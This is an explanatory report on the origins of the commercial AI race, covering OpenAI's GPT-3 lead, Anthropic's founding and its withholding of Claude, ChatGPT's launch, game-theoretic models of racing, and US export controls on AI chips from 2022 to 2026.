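Other labs had the same architecture, so it can't explain OpenAI's lead. Brown and colleagues describe GPT-3 as GPT-2 with a small change to the attention mechanism and "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the data and the length of training.

Chips don't explain why OpenAI beat its American rivals either. Google designed its own AI processors, while OpenAI depended on Microsoft's machines. Microsoft is an even clearer counterexample, because it owned the cluster and had presented Turing-NLG in February 2020, which at 17 billion parameters was the largest model of its kind. Yet OpenAI, not Microsoft, used that cluster to train a model ten times larger.

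Chips explain part of China's delay. *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023), testimony to the US Senate, points out that PanGu-α ran on Huawei's own processors and got far less compute than good practice would recommend. But 17 of the Chinese models Ding and Xiao studied used Nvidia chips, and American export controls on advanced AI chips only began in October 2022. Alibaba planned to train its PLUG model for 120 days on 128 Nvidia A100 chips, a newer type than OpenAI had used, and then cut the time to 35 days. Ding also mentions censorship and a shortage of good Chinese text, but neither seems decisive for 2021. BAAI had assembled 2.3 terabytes of cleaned Chinese text, about four times the size of GPT-3's filtered web data, although its quality may have been lower. Censorship matters most when a company offers a chatbot to the public, which few companies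 were doing yet.

OpenAI needed capital to take part at all, since a non-profit without investors could hardly have planned for the successors to GPT-3. A lack of money can't have kept out Google, Microsoft, Alibaba or Baidu, which could all have paid for a training run that cost several million dollars.

Ding emphasises research culture. He says OpenAI and DeepMind were free to explore, while the best Chinese laboratories had to meet revenue targets and could justify a project like GPT-3 only after someone else had shown that it worked. He offers no measurements to support this specialist's judgement, but the dates are consistent with it. However, it doesn't explain why OpenAI was ahead of DeepMind, which had similar freedom but presented Gopher a year and a half after GPT-3.

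The remaining explanation is that OpenAI was willing to make a large bet before the outcome was clear, and the evidence for this is fairly good. In early 2020 some researchers argued that further scaling was not the way forward, because doubling the size of the best models had improved results on the LAMBADA benchmark by only 1.5%. OpenAI's scaling-law paper forecast that larger models would keep improving, and OpenAI had put the researchers who made this forecast in a position to act on it. All ten are also among the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors, and several left to found Anthropic soon afterwards. One case can't show that the bet was wise when OpenAI made it, since a laboratory whose large model had disappointed would have attracted much less attention.

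A lead of this kind is hard to keep because a published success removes most of the risk for everyone else. The GPT-3 paper gave competitors the number of parameters and training tokens, the mixture of training texts and the results to expect. OpenAI had predicted in its 2018 Charter that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it disclosed neither the model's size nor the compute used to train it.

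## ChatGPT and the unreleased Claude: how the commercial race began, 2021 to 2023

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president for research, resigned with six senior colleagues about half a year after the company presented GPT-3. They founded Anthropic in January 2021, and seven more OpenAI employees soon joined them. By the autumn of 2022 both companies could have released a chatbot to the public. Anthropic held its chatbot back while OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was followed by a commercial race that neither company claims to have wanted.

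### Why the founders left

Anthropic's founders say they left OpenAI over safety and commerce. Roose (2023), who spent several weeks at Anthropic for the New York Times, reports in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* that they had grown concerned OpenAI was becoming too commercial. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, told him "We were the safety and policy leadership of OpenAI". Dario Amodei had also led the teams that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and several co-founders had worked on the scaling laws. They knew better than almost anyone that a company could get a more capable model by paying for more chips and data, and this alarmed them. Dario Amodei later said that the technology consists of simple components and that "anyone can build it if they have enough money".

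*Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile in TIME, gives a more personal account. A person who spoke with Amodei in 2020 told Perrigo that Amodei distrusted Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Amodei said only that his co-founders trusted each other and shared the same values, and he declined to comment on whether he had distrusted others at OpenAI. The two accounts are compatible, since someone who expects a technology to become dangerous will care a lot about who is in charge of it. But the claim of distrust comes from one anonymous source, and the founders had an obvious interest in describing a split with colleagues as a matter of principle.

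### The case for building what one fears

Anthropic's founders first considered doing safety research on other companies' models. They soon decided that they needed powerful models of their own, which meant raising hundreds of millions of dollars for processors. Much of the early money came from wealthy supporters of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, and that took catastrophic risks from AI seriously before most people did. The founders set the company up as a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a public mission against investors' returns.

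Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Roose that if a developer believes language models could threaten human existence, the only responsible thing is to stop building more advanced ones. Amodei had three replies to this objection.

He argued that researchers can't understand the dangers of the most capable models without access to them. This is fairly convincing for research, particularly on a model's internal workings, because OpenAI had kept GPT-3's parameters private. But it does not by itself justify selling the model. Amodei wanted to sell it because he thought that if Anthropic never released anything, its safety methods would stay in the laboratory while the public used less safe products.

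He also argued that danger and safety often come from the same abilities. His example was Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method. The developer gives a model a list of principles to follow, and a second model judges how well the first follows them and corrects it. This works only if the models understand language well enough to recognise a violation, so a more capable model can be easier to make safe. The drawback is that when a safety method also improves the product, every competitor gets a better product to sell.

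His last argument, a moral one, was that if everyone with a conscience refused to build AI, only people without one would build it. Roose found this the least convincing of the three, in part because it depends on Anthropic's motives staying pure when safety starts to drive customers away. Another gap is that the argument treats a careful company as a replacement for a reckless one, when founding it adds a competitor and leaves the reckless one in place.

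Anthropic argues that a careful competitor can change how the others behave. Ben Mann, a co-founder, hoped for a "safety race" in which companies compete to build the safest model. Amodei calls it a race to the top, and in 2024 he could point to policies from OpenAI and Google DeepMind that were similar to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on which safeguards a model needs. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, replied that such commitments are voluntary and could easily give way to the profit motive.

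### The two decisions of 2022

Anthropic finished training its first Claude in the summer of 2022, when it had roughly 50 employees. Amodei decided to continue internal testing instead of releasing it. He told Perrigo that he had wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. In a February 2026 podcast interview reported by NDTV, he said that a release could have pushed other companies to launch models without proper safety checks. Roose gives a somewhat different reason, that employees feared how people might misuse the model. Anthropic's own people gave all these explanations after ChatGPT's success had made the decision look like a sacrifice. Testing, misuse and racing may all have played a part, but it is hard to tell how much each mattered at the time.

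OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. It was mostly a new way of using a model the company already had. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5, an improved version of GPT-3, on example conversations that people had written. Other people then ranked several answers to the same request. A second network learned to predict these rankings, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust the model towards answers that this network scored highly. The resulting chatbot could hold a conversation and refuse some requests.

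OpenAI expected little from ChatGPT. Altman announced it in a single tweet alongside a blog post, and staff labelled it a "low-key research preview", according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). "It couldn't even do arithmetic," said Liam Fedus, OpenAI's head of post-training. According to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2023), a software developer, reproduces, many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice the launch, while others bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. Brockman reported a million users within five days. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, compared ChatGPT with Netscape Navigator, which made the web popular four years after the first browsers.

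### Did fear of a rival hurry OpenAI?

In February 2023 the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had rushed ChatGPT out because they worried that a rival would release a chatbot first. In November 2023 the Atlantic described a rumour inside OpenAI that Anthropic was developing one. The Atlantic's reporters, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, had interviewed ten current and former employees, according to Hendrix (2023) in *The Saga at OpenAI*. OpenAI itself said it wanted to learn from users about the model's strengths and weaknesses.

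These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because a company can want feedback and also want to be first. The low expectations explain why the launch was so casual, but not its date. OpenAI's choice of an older model while it was preparing GPT-4 fits both accounts, because an older model was the quickest to release and also less risky to learn from. Fear of a rival probably affected the timing, but the evidence comes from unnamed employees in two news reports, and the same people may have spoken to both. Their testimony doesn't show that OpenAI would otherwise have kept chatbots from the public for long.

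If the rumour did matter, it is awkward for Anthropic. Anthropic kept Claude from the public, but OpenAI, the competitor whose reaction mattered most, still heard about it, and that may have been enough to make OpenAI hurry.

### Google's response and the release of GPT-4

Google reacted within weeks. *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (The New York Times, 2023) recounts that on a Friday shortly before Christmas 2022, the company's top lawyer, Kent Walker, called in four employees to work over the weekend. By early February, *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) was describing the company's efforts to catch up. Google launched its chatbot Bard in March, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4. Sarah Myers West, who directs the AI Now Institute, an American policy research organisation, called the competition "a race to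 the bottom" in *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* (AI Now Institute). She worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood how they behaved or how people might misuse them.

GPT-4 is a less clear example of haste than Bard. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. In the system card, which describes the model's risks and the tests run on it, OpenAI says it spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch. It says it took that long partly because of what it calls acceleration risk, the risk that competition could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner.

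OpenAI had also asked expert forecasters how the way it launched GPT-4 would affect this risk. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce it, as would a quieter publicity campaign than GPT-3's. OpenAI did not wait the six months. It added that recent launches had shown that quiet publicity has limited effect when anyone can easily try a new ability, which fits the "low-key" release of ChatGPT. On the day GPT-4 came out, Microsoft confirmed that its Bing chatbot had been running on an early version for five weeks. Some of the public had therefore been using the model before OpenAI finished its months of testing.

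### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modeled this kind of competition mathematically nine years before ChatGPT. In the model, several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

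A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, that both know each other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader wins with safety *s*, the follower's expected payoff is (1 − *e*) × *s*. To win instead, the follower must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. Overtaking the leader isn't worth it as long as

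*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ / *e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without tempting the follower to overtake, so it chooses

*s* = min(1, Δ / *e*).

With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety of 0.6 and a 40% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on the assumption that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Outside the model, a close rival still forces the leader to take risks it would rather avoid.

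Both teams lose from this. With a lead of 0.1, the leader's expected payoff is 0.2 and the follower's is 0.1. If the follower promised not to challenge and the leader took full precautions, they would get 1 and 0.5, five times as much each. But the follower would be tempted to break its promise, because it could win with a safety level just under 0.9 and raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.9. Amodei used the same idea when he compared the withheld Claude to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each gain by betraying the other, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

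Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what the teams know. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ. When μ is high, skill matters more than corner-cutting. For an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
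|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team that doesn't know its position still has a fair chance of winning, and cutting precautions would mostly endanger its own success. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose, and a leader that knows its rival is close has to hurry.

The table counts against Anthropic's founding theory but doesn't refute it. When every team knows all capabilities, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 53%. But all the teams in the model have the same preferences, and none can persuade another to change its standards. Anthropic's theory depends on that kind of influence, which would have to offset the risk added by another team.

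### Where real companies differ

The most important difference from the race model is that companies have not been racing to a single finish line. First place on the Epoch Capabilities Index has changed many times since GPT-4, and companies that fall behind stay in business and release models too. Their precautions therefore matter, whereas in the race model a losing team's carelessness harms nobody.

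Safety work and product development also partly overlapped, whereas in the model every precaution reduces speed. Months of testing do delay a release, but the human feedback used to train ChatGPT to refuse some harmful requests also made it pleasant enough to attract a million users in five days.

Companies also know less about each other than the model assumes. In November 2022 OpenAI apparently had only a rumour about Claude. Companies disagree about how dangerous the technology is, too, and one that sees little danger will give up precautions more readily than the teams in the model, which all know the risk. The model also leaves out customers, courts and governments, which could punish carelessness.

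In the formula, the leader's room for caution depends on its lead over the team in second place. For OpenAI in 2023 that team was another American company, so the United States could have a comfortable lead over China while the company in front had very little room for caution. The formula can't be used to calculate how much safety a seven-month lead over China provides, because nobody can convert months of lead into Δ.

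### When companies can cooperate

Three OpenAI researchers had replied to this pessimism before the race began. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) accept that competition can reduce safety and that close rivals make this worse, but they treat the payoffs as something companies and governments can change.

Suppose that a company gets *a* if both it and its rival develop AI responsibly, *b* if only it does, *c* if only the rival does, and *d* if neither does. If it thinks the rival will act responsibly with probability *p*, then acting responsibly is the better choice when

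*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

If, for example, *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1, the left side is 3*p* and the right side is 3*p* + 1. Cutting corners is then always better by one point, however much the company trusts its rival. If a liability law lowers *c*, the reward for cutting corners while the rival is careful, from 4 to 2, the right side becomes *p* + 1, and acting responsibly is better when *p* is above one half. If a customer also rewards companies that are careful even when their rivals are not, raising *b* to 0.5, *p* only has to be above one third. Trust helps only after the incentives have changed, and after that every improvement in the incentives reduces the trust that companies need.

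Askell and colleagues name five conditions that favour cooperation: high trust, a large shared gain if both companies are careful, a small loss for one that is careful alone, a small gain for one that exploits the other's care, and a large shared loss if neither is careful. Drug companies also profit from being early but don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe products too expensive. Rules that an industry sets for itself can work too, especially when a regulator supports them. The American nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's voluntary programme, perhaps because the inspection body has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can impose penalties.

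"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" recommends that AI companies correct false beliefs about the risks, and it calls for joint safety research, more outside oversight and rewards for meeting standards. It also cites the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a careful rival. Repeated contact makes cooperation easier because a company that breaks an agreement can expect retaliation, but the paper warns that very fast progress would leave little time for this.

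By the criteria of Askell and colleagues, the prospects for cooperation on safety were poor in 2022. Little regulation was aimed at AI, customers had no good way to judge a chatbot's safety, and, if Perrigo's source is right, Anthropic's founder had left OpenAI because he distrusted the people who ran it. Their analysis also assumes that being first is worth a lot, which they call uncertain. Later entrants can learn from the leader's mistakes and copy its research, and where that outweighs the advantage of being first, companies have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

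### What newer models change

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while facing the risk of a disaster that would hit both. The firms can go on racing forever when the risk is low, but endless racing is no longer an equilibrium when it is high. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, evenly matched teams race into almost certain disaster. The newer result is more hopeful, provided the firms recognise a high risk when they face one.

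In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. Armstrong and colleagues found ignorance safest, but the teams in their model make no agreements, and they conceded in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of trust. Companies trying to slow down together need to know what the others have, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer result is more relevant to an agreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy and so makes public debate about the risks harder.

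The finding about the number of teams has held up better. *Prizes, Shared Hazard* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) shows that splitting an industry among more companies shifts a fixed amount of resources towards speed.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some evidence from real people. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development brought faster progress and more immediate money, but the player's own risk built up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Attitudes to risk alone could not explain the choices. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind also pushed participants towards unsafe development. This resembles what the newspapers reported about OpenAI in November 2022, but participants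 in a game have no customers or safety staff. Their risk also fell only on themselves, whereas a dangerous AI would harm outsiders too.

### What holding Claude back achieved

ChatGPT appeared about three months after Amodei decided not to release Claude, so if releasing Claude would have started the same race, Anthropic delayed it by only about three months. The effect may have been smaller still, because a chatbot from a little-known company with 50 employees might have attracted less attention than ChatGPT. If the rumour about Claude hurried OpenAI, Anthropic's work brought the race forward even though Anthropic released nothing.

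Claude came out in March 2023, the same month as GPT-4 and Bard. By then, holding it back could no longer prevent a race, and Anthropic needed money. In an online discussion of *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, the company's statement of its strategy, one commenter asked what a public release was for, since it seemed only to add to the race. Another recalled that the limited release had come about two months after the bankruptcy of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that was Anthropic's biggest funder, and about a month before Google invested in the company. The timing suggests a financial motive but doesn't prove one.

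Anthropic's decision not to release Claude failed at first as an attempt to set a norm. Google did not hold Bard back, and OpenAI did not give GPT-4 the additional six months. One reason may be that Anthropic made the decision quietly, and competitors can't follow an example they haven't heard of. In Askell and colleagues' terms, unannounced restraint does not raise a rival's estimate of *p*.

Anthropic did gain credibility. Perrigo found that many people in AI safety took the decision as a sign that the company put safety above money, and Roose observed that its concern with safety had strengthened its executives' influence with regulators and lawmakers. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University who sat on OpenAI's board, argued in a paper she co-wrote in 2023 that the delay was more convincing to outsiders than a promise because it meant giving up a profitable launch. The decision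 was meant to prevent competition, but within a year of ChatGPT's launch it had become a point of competition between the two companies. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Altman complained to Toner that the paper was too critical of OpenAI and too kind to Anthropic.

It is uncertain how much money this credibility cost Anthropic. Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), and Perrigo puts the likely cost in the billions of dollars. Anthropic still kept its place at the frontier. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index from OpenAI.

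## American export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022, less than eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the US Commerce Department cut China off from the best AI chips. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces American export rules, has revised these controls almost every year since, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. Whether the controls produced that advantage, and how long they can preserve it, is in dispute.

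### Why governments can control chips

Governments can control exports of AI chips far more easily than the spread of research papers or downloadable models, because chips are physical goods and only a few companies can make them. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the processors used to train large models, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits beside the processor. Chip factories need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest patterns, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds them.

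The United States applies its export controls to foreign companies through the foreign direct product rules. Under these rules, a chip made in Taiwan can need an American licence if its maker used certain American software, technology or machines, as practically every advanced factory does.

The manufacturing steps are also hard to copy. Extreme ultraviolet machines print with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while older machines use 193. A factory without the newer machines has to build up a fine layer from several coarser exposures, each of which adds cost and another chance of misalignment. HBM is hard to make because it is a stack of memory chips with thousands of vertical connections, and one bad layer can ruin the stack. If each of eight layers bonds correctly with probability *q*, the whole stack works with probability *q*⁸, so 92% of stacks work when *q* is 99% but only about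 a fifth work when it is 82%.

CXMT, China's leading memory company, has a yield of about one-fifth, according to Hindustan Times. It has started making HBM3, a generation of memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022. The eight-layer calculation leaves out faults in the memory chips themselves, but it shows how a factory can do each step fairly well and still throw away most of its output.

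### How the rules define a restricted chip

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the definition:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

The factor of two is there because a multiply-accumulate is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but its TPP stays the same because the bit length is halved. A seller therefore can't lower the figure by quoting the speed at a different precision.

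The October 2022 rule required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia reduced the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second without slowing the processor, and sold the result in China as the A800. It did the same with the H100 to make the H800, which DeepSeek later used. Slower links make it harder to train one model on thousands of chips, but engineers can reduce the problem by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data.

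BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the link-speed condition, so a TPP of at least 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. BIS also added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a designer could have split one restricted chip into several small ones that each stayed under the TPP limit. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 also needed a licence, and somewhat weaker chips fell into a lower tier.

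Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just below these limits. Its TPP is 2,368, below the 2,400 at which one part of the lower tier begins, and its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 at which the other part begins.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 | None without a licence since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 | Free until October 2023 |
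| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | None without a licence since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Free until April 2025, under licence since that summer |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | Licences possible since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | None |

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's processing power but faster memory, which TPP doesn't measure. Memory speed matters when a model writes text, because the chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory for every new token. If the parameters take up 40 gigabytes, an H20 can read them at most 100 times a second and an H100 about 84 times. Reinforcement learning also consists largely of generating answers, so the H20 became more useful as laboratories moved their compute from pre-training to post-training.

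BIS deliberately spared factories for older kinds of chips in its first rules, as Mondaq's October 2022 article *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* explains. The article also warns that the rules' long-term effect would depend on whether Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the European Union adopted similar controls. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of some chipmaking machines in 2023. BIS extended the licence requirement to 21 more countries under an American arms embargo in its own October 2023 rule on such machines, according to Mondaq's *Comment Period For BIS Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Items Export Controls Rules*.

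### Memory, foundries and the diffusion rule

In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with a speed above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of chip, which covered every type in production. Until then, a Chinese company could design its own processor and buy the memory from South Korea. According to Squire Patton Boggs, an American law firm, BIS wanted to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its efforts to build its own chip industry.

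Another gap was in manufacturing. In 2024 analysts found a TSMC chip inside one of Huawei's AI processors, although TSMC was not allowed to supply Huawei. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) told foundries, which make chips designed by other companies, to presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless a trusted designer or packaging company vouches for it. In August 2026 John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, was still asking BIS to make clear that this rule applied, according to the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026).

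The Biden administration's most ambitious rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, never took full effect. BIS issued it in January 2025. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy with few restrictions, arms-embargoed countries such as China could buy almost nothing, and the rest faced national quotas. A customer in the middle tier could still order up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The rule also restricted the export of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

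The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) reports that the administration considered the rule too complicated, bad for innovation and damaging to diplomatic relations. On the same day, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break American law, because Huawei had probably obtained them without a required licence. A Malaysian data centre, for example, could now buy Nvidia chips without a quota but risked penalties for using Huawei's.

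### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to export the H20, and Nvidia said it expected to write off up to 5.5 billion dollars. In July the administration promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the licensed sales. By then Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the chip, and the company had denied building any.

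On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200. According to BIS's *News and Updates*, the bureau began to review applications case by case in January 2026. Chips were eligible if they had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X (TPP 20,919) met these limits, but the B200 and everything else in Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation did not. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

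The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) cap a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. Sellers must also show that the exports won't take production capacity away from American customers, and Chinese buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States, although Pillsbury explains that it may test only a sample from each batch.

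Requiring tests in an American laboratory also lets the government collect its share of the money. Chips from Taiwan have to enter the country to be tested, and a customs notice from the Cargo Systems Messaging Service sets a 25% import duty on chips in two narrow ranges of TPP and memory speed, one covering the H200 and the other the MI325X. Because the duty is on imports, it avoids the US constitution's ban on taxing exports.

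Hindustan Times reports that Beijing then in effect stopped imports of the H200 to make local companies use domestic processors, though many of the chips are said to be in storage in Hong Kong. China's chip shortage in 2026 is therefore partly a result of Chinese policy, and an estimate of what the American controls achieved has to leave that part out.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can train models on Nvidia chips by renting them abroad. The October 2023 rules required a licence to ship chips to any country if the company receiving them, or its parent, had its headquarters in China. But BIS had long advised that its rules didn't cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Data centre operators in Southeast Asia bought the chips and rented them out, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of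 AI chips.

BIS tightened its position in steps. In May 2025 it warned that training models for Chinese companies could be a sign of a forbidden military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. In guidance from May 2026, it told exporters to keep applying for licences to supply Chinese-owned companies abroad, but let data centres that otherwise followed the rules keep operating (BIS, 2026).

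Pressure grew that autumn over Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia that had bought more than 4.8 billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips in two years. Megaspeed denies diverting any to China. According to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after press allegations that tied him to a former Megaspeed executive. Four days later, as Trump set off to meet Xi Jinping, the Commerce Department released a new rule. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* dates the rule's publication to 19 November and says it aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rule also formally ended the diffusion framework, which BIS had stopped enforcing 18 months earlier.

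The central provision, section 744.24, applies to data centres at "any destination worldwide". An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre gives, or will give, companies from China or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Data centres that share workloads count as one. BIS decides each application individually, and there are no exceptions to the licence requirement. If a data centre's operator refuses to reveal enough about its customers and their owners, BIS presumes that the exporter knew.

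National Law Review converts the limit into 758 H100s or H200s, or 334 B200s. The limit of 12 million TPP equals 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, a reasonable rate for a training run, repeating GPT-3's training would take 12 days, DeepSeek-V3's about four months and GPT-4's two years. The limit therefore lets Chinese companies rent enough compute for experiments and medium-sized models, but training a new frontier model would need a licence.

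Operators who already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, wherever the computing power ends up, but exempts recipients headquartered in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, where only preapproved companies are exempt. Under another part of the rule, a foundry needs a licence to deliver advanced chips unless BIS recognises the company that designed them.

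The rule has at least two weak points. It doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because chips that stay in the country aren't exported, and its legal basis is uncertain. BIS now says the 2023 rules already banned large rentals to Chinese companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) contrasts this with the bureau's earlier advice and its support for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it the power explicitly. BIS would hardly have needed the bill if it already had that power. WilmerHale also notes that the announcement credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue it.

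### Where China's compute comes from

Remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Institute for Progress figures in Hindustan Times. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports the think tank's projection that the remote access share could reach a third by the end of 2027. The smuggling figure is necessarily rough because smuggled sales aren't publicly recorded. The institute has argued against selling advanced chips to China, and high estimates of leakage support its case.

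These figures, if about right, show roughly how much stricter enforcement could achieve. Suppose that rented chips make up 24% of Chinese compute and smuggled chips 20%, and that Chinese laboratories depend on them as much as the country as a whole does. If China lost all the rented chips and replaced none of them, the American advantage would rise from 16 times to 21 times. If it lost the smuggled chips too, the advantage would rise to 29 times. These are upper limits, because smuggled chips already in China will keep working and some rentals will continue under the 12-million limit or through middlemen. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a Chinese consultancy, expects some leasing to move to places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. Section 744.24 applies there too, but American officials would first have to find out who the real customer is.

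Domestic chips are the main alternative, but each is far weaker than Nvidia's best. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, while Nvidia's Rubin reaches 35 to 50 quadrillion, depending on the task. On paper, matching one Rubin would take 18 to 25 Ascends. Rubin's memory is also about five times as fast. The Ascend's TPP would be about 8,000, half that of the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022.

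Huawei can partly compensate by linking more chips together, if it can get enough of them. Its manufacturer, the state-backed foundry SMIC, has limited capacity and can't make the most advanced chips, largely because it struggles to obtain the best machines. Some machines have reached China despite the controls. In February 2026 the American toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay a $252 million penalty for sending about $126 million worth of equipment through South Korea to a blacklisted Chinese company.

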